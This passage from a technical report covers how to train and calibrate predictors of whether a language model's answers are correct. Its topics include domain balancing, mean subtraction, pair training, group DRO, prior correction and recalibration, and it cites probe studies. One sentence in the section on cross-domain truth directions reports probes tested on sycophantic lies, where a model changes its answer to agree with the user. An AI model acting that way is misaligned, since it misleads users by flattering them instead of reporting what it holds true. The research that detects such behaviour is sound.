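
Without the domain's intercept, the score no longer reflects the domain's base accuracy, but it also isn't corrected for where the domain's hidden states lie. A history question could then outscore a chemistry question just because w·m_d, the dot product of the probe's weights and the domain's mean hidden state, is larger for history.

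Hidden states often identify the domain almost perfectly, so the weights w can raise every score in domain A by the same amount. Lowering A's intercept b_A by that amount leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged. Some of A's base accuracy may therefore end up in w and affect predictions in new domains that resemble A. Penalising large values of w, but not of the intercepts, discourages this.

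When fine-tuning a language model as the predictor, the builder can avoid the ambiguity by fixing each domain's intercept at logit(π_d), adding it to the output during training and removing it afterwards. The output then has the same target as under per-domain balancing, but no example needs a large weight. A domain where the answering model is always right or always wrong would need an infinite intercept, so the builder has to merge it with another domain or leave it out.

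### Subtracting each domain's mean

Mean subtraction changes the inputs. The builder averages the hidden states of a domain's training cases and subtracts that average from each of them:

h′ = h − h̄_d

Subtracting each domain's mean removes any constant difference between domains, such as one caused by topic or question format. In the two-domain example, the difference between the average correct and incorrect cases gave the probe the direction δ + 0.625 × (m_A − m_B). After the subtraction, the direction is 0.625 × δ, without the term that separates the domains.

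However, mean subtraction also removes real differences in knowledge. Since 90% of A's cases are correct, A's mean lies close to its correct cases, while B's mean lies closer to its incorrect ones. The table gives each group's average position along δ, scaled so that correct and incorrect cases are 1 apart.

| | A, correct | A, incorrect | B, correct | B, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After subtracting the domain's mean | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
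| After subtracting the midpoint m_d | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the average position is 0 in both domains, although the model answers three times as many questions correctly in A. A single threshold also works badly, because the best one for B, about 0.2, would reject a typical correct answer in A. Subtracting the midpoint instead avoids both problems, but it requires graded answers from every domain, including any new one.

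For a linear probe, subtracting a domain's mean shifts all its scores equally, so the builder can rank questions in a new domain without knowing the mean. Using a shared threshold or a non-linear probe requires estimating the mean from a batch of questions in the new domain. If the batch has only one question, h′ is always zero because the mean is computed from that question alone. With 25 questions, the standard error of the average score is a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. If the batch mixes two unfamiliar domains, subtracting its mean does not remove the difference between them.

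Projection avoids the need for a batch. For two domains, let u be the vector of length 1 that points from one midpoint to the other, and remove that direction from every hidden state:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

The same formula applies to questions from new domains. It also removes any part of δ that lies along u, and it doesn't correct for other directions in which a new domain may differ. The builder should use midpoints here as well, because the difference between the ordinary means of A and B includes 0.6 × δ, which is information about correctness.

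### Truth probes with and without mean subtraction

*How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online report from 2024, is the closest published comparison, though it subtracts the mean of the answers to one question instead of the mean of a domain. It tested about 1,500 probes that separate true from false statements in the hidden states of Llama-2-13b-chat. The probes covered eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, and each was trained on one dataset and tested on all of them.

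Subtracting the question mean clearly helped principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using labels. It helped logistic regression much less, probably because differences between questions account for most of the variation in hidden states, and labels already let logistic regression ignore most of those differences. When every question has one true and one false statement, subtraction doesn't change the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements.

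The comparison provides little evidence about pools with unequal base accuracies. Each probe was trained on a single dataset, so telling datasets apart could not improve its performance. Most of the tests also compared answers to the same question, which cancels any constant that the question or dataset adds to a linear probe's score. The report therefore gives some reason to expect centring to help little when a probe already uses labels, but it does not test centring on unequal pools, where it should matter most.

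### Training on pairs from the same domain

The builder can also remove base accuracy by training only on comparisons within a domain. Take a correct case i and an incorrect case j from domain d, with scores s_i and s_j. If the log-odds of a correct answer are s + b_d, and exactly one of the two is correct, the probability that it is i is

exp(s_i + b_d) / (exp(s_i + b_d) + exp(s_j + b_d)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

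The intercept cancels, so the builder never has to estimate it. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = ln(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

A tie gives a loss of 0.69. If the correct case scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31.

Conditional logistic regression applies the same idea to a whole domain. It maximises the probability that the cases observed to be correct are the correct ones, given how many are correct in that domain. For domain A, this means comparing the actual set of 90 correct answers with about 17 trillion possible sets of 90. Recursive formulas make the calculation feasible, but sampling pairs is simpler and works with a fine-tuned language model.

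The pair loss is a smooth substitute for the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses that share, called the pairwise ranking error, to measure how well language models rank their own solutions. This error equals 1 minus AUROC, apart from the treatment of ties, so training on same-domain pairs targets within-domain AUROC almost directly.

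Large domains can dominate the pairs. Domain A has 900 pairs and domain B has 2,100, which is a reasonable balance. But if B had 1,000 questions with the same base accuracy, it would have 210,000 pairs, over 99% of the total. Dividing each domain's summed loss by its number of pairs gives every domain the same total weight. The pairs are also far from independent, since A's 900 pairs all use the same ten incorrect answers.

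At test time, the predictor needs no information about a domain to rank that domain's questions. But adding 5 to every score in domain A would not change the loss, so the scores are not probabilities and may not be comparable between domains. Domains without both labels contribute no pairs.

For a question-only predictor, the two paired cases must be different questions, because the predictor gives every answer to the same question the same score. An answer-level predictor can also learn from a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, which removes differences in question difficulty as well as domain. Campos and colleagues included one such method, linear artificial tomography, in their study of code. For each problem with a passing and a failing program, the method takes the difference between the hidden states for the two programs. It then uses the main direction of variation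 among these differences as the probe. The predictors in that study ranked programs for the same problem only weakly, so pairing does not guarantee good ranking.

Pairing holds the question constant, but when the wrong answers are invented, a probe can still learn to detect the alterations instead of the errors that models make themselves. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained a probe on the difference between the hidden states for a response and for a corrupted copy of it, with corruptions that included swapped names, altered numbers and flipped negations. When trained on all kinds of corruption combined, the probe scored 0.710 on TruthfulQA but only 0.571 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. Training on any one kind alone gave lower scores on both.

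### Whether one direction works in every domain

Domain intercepts, mean subtraction and pair training all remove constant shifts between domains. With a linear probe, they still rely on one direction separating correct from incorrect answers in every domain, so removing the shift is not enough if, for example, history and mathematics need different directions.

Most of the evidence comes from probes for true and false statements. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA alone. Its accuracy was 82% on TruthfulQA and 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained on 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which belonged to three other types. Accuracy rose to 69%, and a probe based on the difference between averages reached 70%. Asking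 the model to judge the answers gave 65%.

Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added types of task, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

Liu and colleagues supplied the answers themselves, so they controlled the mix of labels, and it did not depend on how often the tested model was right. For multiple-choice questions, they picked a wrong option at random. For most other questions, GPT-4-turbo wrote a plausible false answer. They capped each training set at 800 examples, which limits differences in size. The main text gives no ratio of correct to incorrect examples, but the construction suggests that it was roughly equal. The gain from 54% to about 70% is therefore evidence that variety in the training data helps, rather than evidence about balancing.

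Two newer studies support training on several domains together. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built sets of true and false statements of five kinds, such as logical, fictional and ethical ones. At least four of the sets had equal numbers of true and false statements. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each one, including the sycophantic lies.

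Ying and colleagues also removed directions from the hidden states one at a time. The first few directions from joint training worked in every domain. After removing four, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance in the others. A probe trained on one domain can therefore mix general and domain-specific signals, even when the two labels are equally common.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for correct and incorrect answers. Probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.39–0.66 on others. Joint training raised the range to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The results also support the simple picture of two clusters separated by δ. After the hidden states were reduced to a few dimensions, classifying each case by its distances to the average correct case and the average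 incorrect case worked about as well as a trained probe. The experiments used answers supplied by the datasets, not the models' own.

Other results are less encouraging. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found little similarity between probes trained on different tasks, and combining several probes did not produce reliable transfer. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reported that detectors performed close to chance outside their training distribution. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer weakened when judging a statement took even a few steps of computation. A predictor trained on factual questions may therefore do poorly at predicting success in mathematics, even if the builder removes the difference in base accuracy.

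Campos and colleagues tried to find a more stable set of directions by intervening in the model. They asked a model whether a program was correct, then replaced part of its hidden state with the same part from another case. They learned which part made the model's verdict follow the other case, and so found a small subspace that controlled the verdict. Using only programs that the model had judged correctly, they trained a probe on that subspace to predict the verdict. They treated the probe's confidence as a sign that the verdict was right. On Qwen3-Coder, this score's AUROC after a change of programming language was on average 0.04 higher than that of the best method without interventions. The advantage did not hold consistently for a second model or for a change of benchmark.

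### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes what training tries to minimise. For a self-knowledge predictor, the builder would make one group from each combination of domain and label, such as incorrect answers in A. If L_g is the average loss in group g, the goal is

minimise the largest L_g over all groups

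The domain-only baseline does badly by this standard. It gives A's incorrect answers a 90% chance of being correct, so their average loss is 2.30, compared with 0.11 for A's correct answers. The best domain-only predictor under group DRO gives every question a 50% chance, for a loss of 0.69 in all four groups, so base accuracy no longer helps.

A typical training step works as follows:

1. Calculate the average loss in each group.
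2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × L_g), where η sets how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the predictor using the weighted sum of the group losses.

Per-domain balancing fixes the weights before training, while group DRO repeatedly shifts weight during training towards the group with the highest current loss. The predictor needs no domain label at test time, but its probabilities no longer reflect the language model's base accuracy.

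Group DRO can fail badly if one domain is unpredictable. Suppose the model guesses in a multiple-choice domain, and nothing in the question or answer reveals which guesses are right. No predictor can get the loss below 0.69 for both the correct and the incorrect answers in that domain. A predictor that outputs 50% for every question in every domain has a loss of 0.69 in every group, so it is optimal under group DRO even if the other domains are easy to predict. Training may still improve predictions in the other domains, but the objective does not require it. Grading errors can have a similar effect by making the loss in a small group impossible to reduce.

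Small groups are a problem even with perfect grading because their average losses are noisy and easy to overfit, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Twenty domains would give 40 groups, some with only a handful of cases. The method also doesn't protect groups that are absent from training. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) is more exact, stating that the guarantee covers new domains that are mixtures of the training distributions. A new mix of history and chemistry questions could qualify if both subjects were in the pool, but law questions probably would not.

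### Results from other text classifiers

Work on other classifiers suggests that simple resampling is hard to outperform. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared 18 training methods on text from two sources. The positive label applied to about 20% of the training cases from one source and 80% from the other, and the test data reversed these rates. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of source and label, averaged over five runs.

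| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Repeating rarer cases | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Discarding commoner cases | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Resampling, by either repeating or discarding cases, raised the average by 7 or 8 points, while group DRO did no better than ordinary training. Training batches contained equal numbers of cases from both sources, so equal domain sizes alone did not prevent the problem. Methods that try to make the hidden representations of different sources similar averaged 0.56 to 0.58. Resampling also helped consistently on three more datasets, where the groups differed by sex, race or genre instead of source.

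Tan and colleagues note that the success of resampling agrees with earlier findings by Idrissi and colleagues (2022). Sagawa and colleagues (2020) also found that discarding examples can work better than repeating them. In this experiment, the difference between discarding and repeating is too small to show which works better, since results on single datasets varied by 0.02 to 0.05 between runs.

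Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2023, has two stages. The builder first trains the whole classifier normally, then freezes everything except the last layer and refits that layer on a small set with balanced groups. The assumption is that the classifier has already learned useful features but its last layer relies too heavily on the shortcut. With a fine-tuned self-knowledge predictor, the builder could learn the features from the full pool and would need balanced data only for the second stage. Fitting a linear probe on a frozen language model already resembles that stage, so the method would add little to a probe fitted on balanced data.

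These methods rank differently across studies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO usually corrected classifiers more strongly than last-layer retraining, though it took longer to train. Tan and colleagues found the opposite ranking on average. Neither result justifies choosing either method for correctness prediction without a test.

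The experiment by Tan and colleagues resembles a correctness pool with base accuracies of 20% and 80%, but its measure, worst-group accuracy, may exaggerate how much balancing would improve ranking. When the rates are reversed, the log-odds learned in ordinary training are off by 2.77 in each source, and balanced training halves that error. Balancing can therefore raise worst-group accuracy by moving scores relative to a fixed threshold, even if the classifier ranks cases within each source no better than before.

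The test data also came from the same two sources as the training data. A self-knowledge predictor may face questions from a domain outside its training groups, and its pool may have twenty domains instead of two. Tan and colleagues warn that removing the link between group and label becomes much harder with many rare groups. In their tests, the difference in label rates is also misleading because it reverses, whereas a language model's weakness in one subject may be real and lasting.

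## Restoring calibrated probabilities after balancing

A language model can have a real and lasting weakness in a subject, but a predictor trained on balanced labels doesn't reflect it. Correct answers had half of the weight in every domain of its training data, so it predicts as if the language model answered half of the questions in each domain correctly. In the two-domain example, a predictor that learned nothing about individual questions would output 50% for every question, although the language model is right 90% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B.

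### Prior correction

The builder can remove this error without retraining the predictor. As shown earlier, the log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of the evidence from the individual case and the logit of the domain's base accuracy. Balancing changes only the second term, and prior correction puts the right value back:

log-odds in use = predictor's log-odds + logit(π_use) − logit(π_train)

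π_use is the base accuracy where the predictor is used, and π_train is the weighted share of correct answers in the training data. After per-domain balancing, π_train is 0.5 and its logit is 0, so the builder only has to add logit(π_use) to the predictor's output logit.

The correction is easiest to calculate in odds. A balanced score of 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3. In domain A, the odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1, so the corrected odds are 7/3 × 9 = 21, a probability of about 0.95. In domain B, the odds are 3 to 7, so the corrected odds are 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, a probability of 0.50.

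| Balanced score | Base accuracy 90% | Base accuracy 30% | Base accuracy 3.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.23 |

π_train should be the weighted share of correct answers in the question's own domain, which may differ from the share in the whole pool. Global label balancing leaves 86% of A's weight on correct answers, so a predictor trained that way may already give a typical question in A a score of 0.86. Adding logit(0.9) to the log-odds would raise that score to 0.98. The correct shift is logit(0.9) − logit(0.86), or about 0.41, which gives 0.90. Pair training and group DRO don't fix π_train at a known value, so the builder has to estimate the whole shift from graded answers.

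The formula is much older than language models. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved it for two classes. With a balanced training set and a predicted probability p, Elkan's version is

p_use = π_use · p / (π_use · p + (1 − π_use)(1 − p))

Elkan also considered it reasonable, when the future base rate is unknown, to train on a 50:50 mix and correct the probabilities later. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula for any number of classes and describe it as already well known.

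In political science, *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) deals with events such as wars, which can be thousands of times rarer than non-events. Zelig, a statistics package that implements the paper's method, requires the user to supply the true share of events and offers two corrections, prior correction (the default) and weighting. The teaching notes *Rare Events* define the weight for each label as its true share divided by its share in the sample. Weighting would be a poor choice after per-domain balancing because it restores the original mix of labels during training, which brings back the domain shortcut.

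Prior correction assumes that a domain's correct answers look the same in use as in training, and that its incorrect answers do too. Saerens and colleagues point out that this holds if the builder selected training cases only by label. Per-domain balancing meets that condition in a familiar domain because its weights depend only on domain and label. The balanced predictor must also be well calibrated on balanced data from each domain. If it is overconfident in history and underconfident in chemistry, adding a constant in each domain won't fix either problem.

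To decide whether to answer, the builder can move the threshold instead of correcting the probabilities. Suppose that giving a wrong answer is four times as bad as withholding a right one, and that the other two outcomes do no harm. Elkan's rule then gives a threshold of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, which corresponds to 0.31 in A and 0.90 in B on the balanced scale. With a single threshold on uncorrected scores, the system would therefore withhold too many answers in A, give too many in B, or both.

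### Evidence from clinical prediction

Medical researchers often balance their data because most outcomes they want to predict are rare. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) found that balancing made the calibration of logistic regression models worse without improving their discrimination.

Later papers also report that correcting class imbalance can harm calibration. The literature review in *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a study of deaths after heart surgery, reports that common corrections did not raise the AUROC of logistic regression and made it systematically overestimate risk. It also cites a study in which resampling raised apparent discrimination for some machine-learning algorithms but often produced poorly calibrated models.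 According to *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction*, moving the decision threshold can sometimes improve classification by a similar amount without harming calibration. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained without correction were always calibrated as well as or better than corrected ones, but describes it as unclear how far such results extend across real clinical models and algorithms.

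The formula predicts these overestimates. If 5% of patients have an outcome and a researcher balances the labels, a patient with a true risk of 5% gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 20% gets 83%. Prior correction would undo this shift, so poor calibration is a reason to correct the probabilities and doesn't by itself rule out balancing.

The AUROC results are a stronger argument against balancing, but they mostly concern global balancing. Elkan gives a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from global balancing. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so changing the class proportions changes only its estimate of the base rate. Elkan also found that the proportions have little effect on how standard decision trees grow, although they can strongly affect pruning. Per-domain balancing is meant to break the link between domain and label. It changes the mix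 of domains within each label, and so also changes what the classifier learns about each class. The clinical studies are good evidence that equal numbers of each label have no special value, but they don't test whether breaking this link improves ranking within domains.

### Estimating the correction from graded answers

In a familiar domain, the builder already knows the base accuracy from the original, unweighted training data. In a new domain, the most direct way to estimate it is to grade a small random sample of the language model's answers.

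| Method | What the builder estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | The share of correct answers, for use in prior correction | Correct and incorrect answers have the same score distributions as in training |
| Fitting an intercept | One constant to add to every log-odds score | All scores are wrong by the same amount |
| Platt scaling | A constant and a multiplier for the log-odds | The true log-odds are a straight-line function of the score |
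| Isotonic regression | A non-decreasing step function | A higher score never means a lower chance of being correct |

Fitting an intercept can give a different result from counting. Suppose the style of questions in a new domain adds 1 to every log-odds score. Counting gives the right base accuracy but leaves the extra 1 in the scores, whereas a fitted intercept corrects for both the base accuracy and the extra 1.

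Platt scaling also handles a change in how informative the scores are. If the predictor's evidence is half as strong in the new domain, the multiplier is 0.5, and balanced scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25 before the constant is added. If the builder has only a few grades from each of many domains, they could fit one multiplier for all domains and a separate constant for each.

Estimates of base accuracy from small samples are uncertain. If 30 of 100 graded answers are correct, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval is 21% to 39%. Over that interval, a balanced score of 0.70 corresponds to a restored probability between 0.38 and 0.60. In a domain with a base accuracy of 3.2%, a sample of 100 has a 4% chance of containing no correct answers, which would make the logit of the estimated base accuracy infinite. Adding 0.5 to the counts of both correct and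 incorrect answers keeps it finite.

Corrections borrowed from another domain may not work. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, studied a related problem, language models' tendency to prefer certain answer options, such as "No" or "B". They averaged each option's log-probability over a small calibration set in which each option was correct equally often, then subtracted that average from the option's log-probability on other questions. About 100 calibration questions were enough for stable results.

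They then applied corrections from one setting to another and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. Transfers succeeded 22% of the time between datasets and about 10% of the time between models or between prompts. These corrections adjust the model's choice of answer, so the percentages may not apply to correctness predictors. The low success rates are still a reason to measure the shift again when the dataset, model or prompt changes.

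### Estimating it without grades

Two methods can estimate the base accuracy in the new domain from scores without grades. Both assume that only the proportions of correct and incorrect answers have changed.

One method uses a threshold. Suppose that in earlier tests, 70% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones scored above 0.5. If 42% of answers in the new domain do so, the base accuracy π satisfies

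0.42 = 0.70π + 0.30(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.30. With 1,000 ungraded answers, sampling noise alone gives this estimate a standard error of about 3.9 points, similar to that from grading 138 answers. A weaker predictor would give a less precise estimate, because the noise is divided by the difference between the two rates, here 0.40.

Saerens and colleagues proposed another method, based on the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm:

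1. Start with the base accuracy from training, which is 50% after per-domain balancing.
2. Correct every score using the current estimate of the base accuracy.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose 40% of the answers in a new domain have a balanced score of 0.8 and the rest have 0.2. The estimated correct-answer rate starts at 0.50, moves to 0.44, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36, and settles at 0.33. If every answer had a score of 0.5, the estimate would stay at 0.50 however many answers the builder collected, because the scores would contain no evidence about the rate.

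Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with two classes. They trained a neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to sets of 1,000 cases in which the share of the first class ranged from 10% to 90%. The estimates are averages over ten runs.

| True share | EM estimate | Threshold estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
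| 70% | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods estimated extreme shares as closer to 50% than they were, though EM's error was smaller. At a true share of 10%, a balanced score of 0.70 should become 0.21, but it becomes 0.29 with the EM estimate and 0.34 with the threshold estimate. Adjusting with EM still improved classification at that share, raising accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true share.

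These conditions were favourable because the training and test cases came from the same two distributions. A new domain of questions can easily break the assumption. In the threshold example, suppose that only 60% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones in the new domain score above 0.5. If the true base accuracy is 30%, then 32% of all answers will score above 0.5, and the method will estimate a base accuracy of 5%. Without grades, the builder can't tell whether the new domain is harder or the predictor gives lower scores there for some other reason.

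Ungraded scores are more useful for monitoring a familiar domain. Saerens and colleagues also describe a likelihood-ratio test for whether the proportions have changed. In their artificial data, the test detected the change in every run where the true share was not 50%, and raised no false alarms in the ten runs where the share was 50%. A builder could use a similar test to decide when to grade a new sample.

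If the base accuracy remains uncertain, the builder can test the predictor over a range of plausible values. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proposes a version of cross-entropy for this, which averages performance over a range of class proportions and accounts for how serious each type of error is.

### Recalibration on new models and domains

Hayes and colleagues tested how well graded answers can recalibrate a correctness predictor. They applied Pinocchio to four language models that had supplied none of its training data. For each model, they fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to 100 graded answers and measured ECE on the rest, averaging the results over 25 random splits.

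| Answering model | AUROC before recalibration | ECE before recalibration | ECE with Platt scaling | ECE with isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.828 | 0.213 | 0.080 | 0.059 |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.801 | 0.282 | 0.078 | 0.055 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.825 | 0.296 | 0.066 | 0.052 |
| granite-4.1-30b | 0.793 | 0.251 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

The predictor ranked these models' answers well, but its probabilities were far off, probably in part because these models had lower base accuracies than most of the models in its training data. The experiment doesn't separate that cause from other changes in the scores.

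Recalibration also worked when Hayes and colleagues left whole domains out of training. With about 100 grades from each excluded domain, ECE over all four folds fell from 0.271 to 0.050 with Platt scaling and to 0.080 with isotonic regression. Recalibration did not restore the AUROC that the predictor lost on unseen domains. Platt scaling cannot change the ranking if its multiplier is positive, and isotonic regression can change it only by adding ties.

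A weak predictor can therefore have a low ECE after recalibration. Hayes and colleagues also asked the answering models to state their own confidence. Isotonic regression cut the ECE of these stated confidences from 0.299 to 0.009, far below Pinocchio's 0.107 on the same test set. But their AUROC was only 0.644, compared with Pinocchio's 0.863, and their Brier score was worse (0.231 compared with 0.164). If a predictor can't rank answers in a new domain, Platt scaling will give almost every answer the same probability, close to the domain's base accuracy.

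Kapoor and colleagues give an example of good ranking with poor calibration. They tested their fine-tuned predictors on 62 easy programming problems, although the training data contained no programming. For comparison, they prompted each model to judge its own answers.

| Answering model | Share correct | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, fine-tuned | ECE, prompted | ECE, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
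| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |

LLaMA-2-7B solved only 3.2% of the problems. If the predictor was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.464 would mean that its average prediction was about 50%. Kapoor and colleagues had applied temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds score by the same number, but they fitted that number on held-out data from the original training mixture. Fitting it on programming data couldn't have helped much, because temperature scaling leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged.

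The AUROC of 0.800 is much less certain than it looks. LLaMA-2-7B solved only two problems (3.2%), so the AUROC is computed from just 120 correct–incorrect pairs. By the formula given earlier for chance variation, it is only 1.4 standard deviations above 0.5. The evidence for Mistral-7B is much stronger, because its AUROC of 0.851, with 17 correct answers, is more than four standard deviations above chance.

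Two correct answers are also too few for an accurate correction. A 95% interval for the base accuracy runs from about 1% to 11%, so a balanced score of 0.70 could mean a probability from 2% to 22%. Even at 22%, the answer is probably wrong, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 should withhold it.

### Whether base accuracy belongs in the prediction

When requests come from several known domains, leaving out base accuracy leads to worse decisions. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only one of two answers, and the balanced scores are 0.30 for the answer from A and 0.70 for the answer from B. The corrected probabilities are 0.79 for A and 0.50 for B, so the answer from B is more than twice as likely to be wrong. A reviewer who relied on the balanced scores would check the answer from A instead.

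Pooling benchmarks can raise AUROC substantially, as one of Hayes and colleagues' illustrations shows. They represented the questions sent to an imagined telehealth service with 1,006 responses from five benchmarks, covering chemistry, graduate-level science, college-level questions with images, short factual questions and Humanity's Last Exam. Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.898 on this pool, but only 0.630 to 0.773 within each of the same benchmarks in the main test set. Base accuracy on those test-set benchmarks ranged from 17% to 88%, and a domain-only baseline would have reached an AUROC of about 0.81. The two sets of responses differ, so the comparison is approximate, but much of the 0.898 probably comes from differences between benchmarks. A service that received only chemistry questions should expect an AUROC closer to the 0.671 that Pinocchio reached on ChemBench.

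Removing names from Pinocchio's input gives a more direct, though incomplete, measure of what this kind of information adds. Removing the names of both the benchmark and the answering model lowers pooled AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model's name lowers it to 0.850, so also removing the benchmark's name accounts for the other 0.037, about three quarters of the total loss. The split could be different if the benchmark's name were removed first, but removing it alone was not tested.

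The 0.037 may understate the value of base accuracy, because a question's wording often reveals its benchmark even without the name. It may also partly reflect other information the names carry, such as the expected answer format or how strictly answers are graded. Because the figures are pooled, they don't show whether the names improved ranking within any benchmark.

Base accuracy doesn't affect ranking within a single domain, so the history tutor can use balanced scores to find the questions the model is most likely to get wrong. But if the tutor should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be correct, its builder needs to know the model's base accuracy in history to set the threshold.

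Using a base accuracy from one domain can badly miscalibrate probabilities in a new one. In the earlier example, domain C resembles A, but using A's base accuracy there would turn a balanced score of 0.5 into 0.90, although the model answers only 40% of C's questions correctly. Updating the language model can cause a similar problem in a familiar domain, because the old base accuracy may no longer apply.

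These arguments favour training a balanced predictor and storing base accuracies in a separate table. The builder can then add a domain's base accuracy where it is known, estimate it from about 100 graded answers where it isn't, and replace it after an update without retraining. If the predictor learned base accuracy during training, the builder can still shift its scores, but cannot easily tell how much of a score came from the domain and how much from the question.

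Balancing can make the predictor worse at ranking answers, for example by putting large weights on a few rare ones. If requests will always come from the training domains in stable proportions, ordinary training on the original labels may work as well or better. For other uses, Hayes and colleagues recommend testing the predictor on graded answers from the intended setting. They advise Platt scaling or isotonic regression if its probabilities have shifted but it still ranks answers well, and further fine-tuning if its ranking has also got worse.

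## Comparing balancing choices on held-out domains

The case for balancing within domains rests mostly on derivations, so anyone building a predictor has to test it. The baseline should be pooling the domains without balancing them. Pooling takes no extra work and already helps in unfamiliar domains, so a balancing rule is worth using only if it does better than pooling alone.

### What plain pooling achieves

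In an early comparison from 2022, Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a 52-billion-parameter model to predict from the question alone whether it knew the answer. They trained it once on only TriviaQA and once on a mix of TriviaQA, LAMBADA, arithmetic questions and Python programming tasks.

| Test task | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, TriviaQA only | Brier score, four tasks |
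|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python tasks | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

GSM8K is the only task that neither predictor was trained on, and AUROC on it rose by 0.128. The improvements on arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python are less informative, because the four-task predictor was trained on those tasks.

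The larger pool may have improved results on GSM8K because it included arithmetic, which is closer to GSM8K's word problems than trivia is, and not because it was more varied.

Another test suggests that the four-task predictor learned to do more than recognise domains. Kadavath and colleagues added parts of a worked solution to GSM8K problems as hints. The predicted probability of success generally rose as they revealed more of the solution, and rose more consistently for the four-task predictor than for the one trained on trivia. Worked solutions that led to a wrong answer produced lower predicted probabilities than correct ones, and hints from unrelated problems also lowered them. The domain was always GSM8K, so recognising it can't explain these changes.

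*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on variety because the researchers kept the training set at 1,800 examples while changing the sources of the examples. They measured ranking with the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which is computed by discarding the least certain answers first and tracking the average quality of the rest. A random order scores 0 on average, and the best possible order scores 1.

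The table shows results for a small neural network that takes hidden states from a middle layer as input. Each figure is an average over three datasets of questions with short answers.

| Source of the 1,800 training examples | PRR, Llama-3.1-8B | PRR, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several other datasets, some with the same kind of task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
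| One other dataset with the same kind of task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
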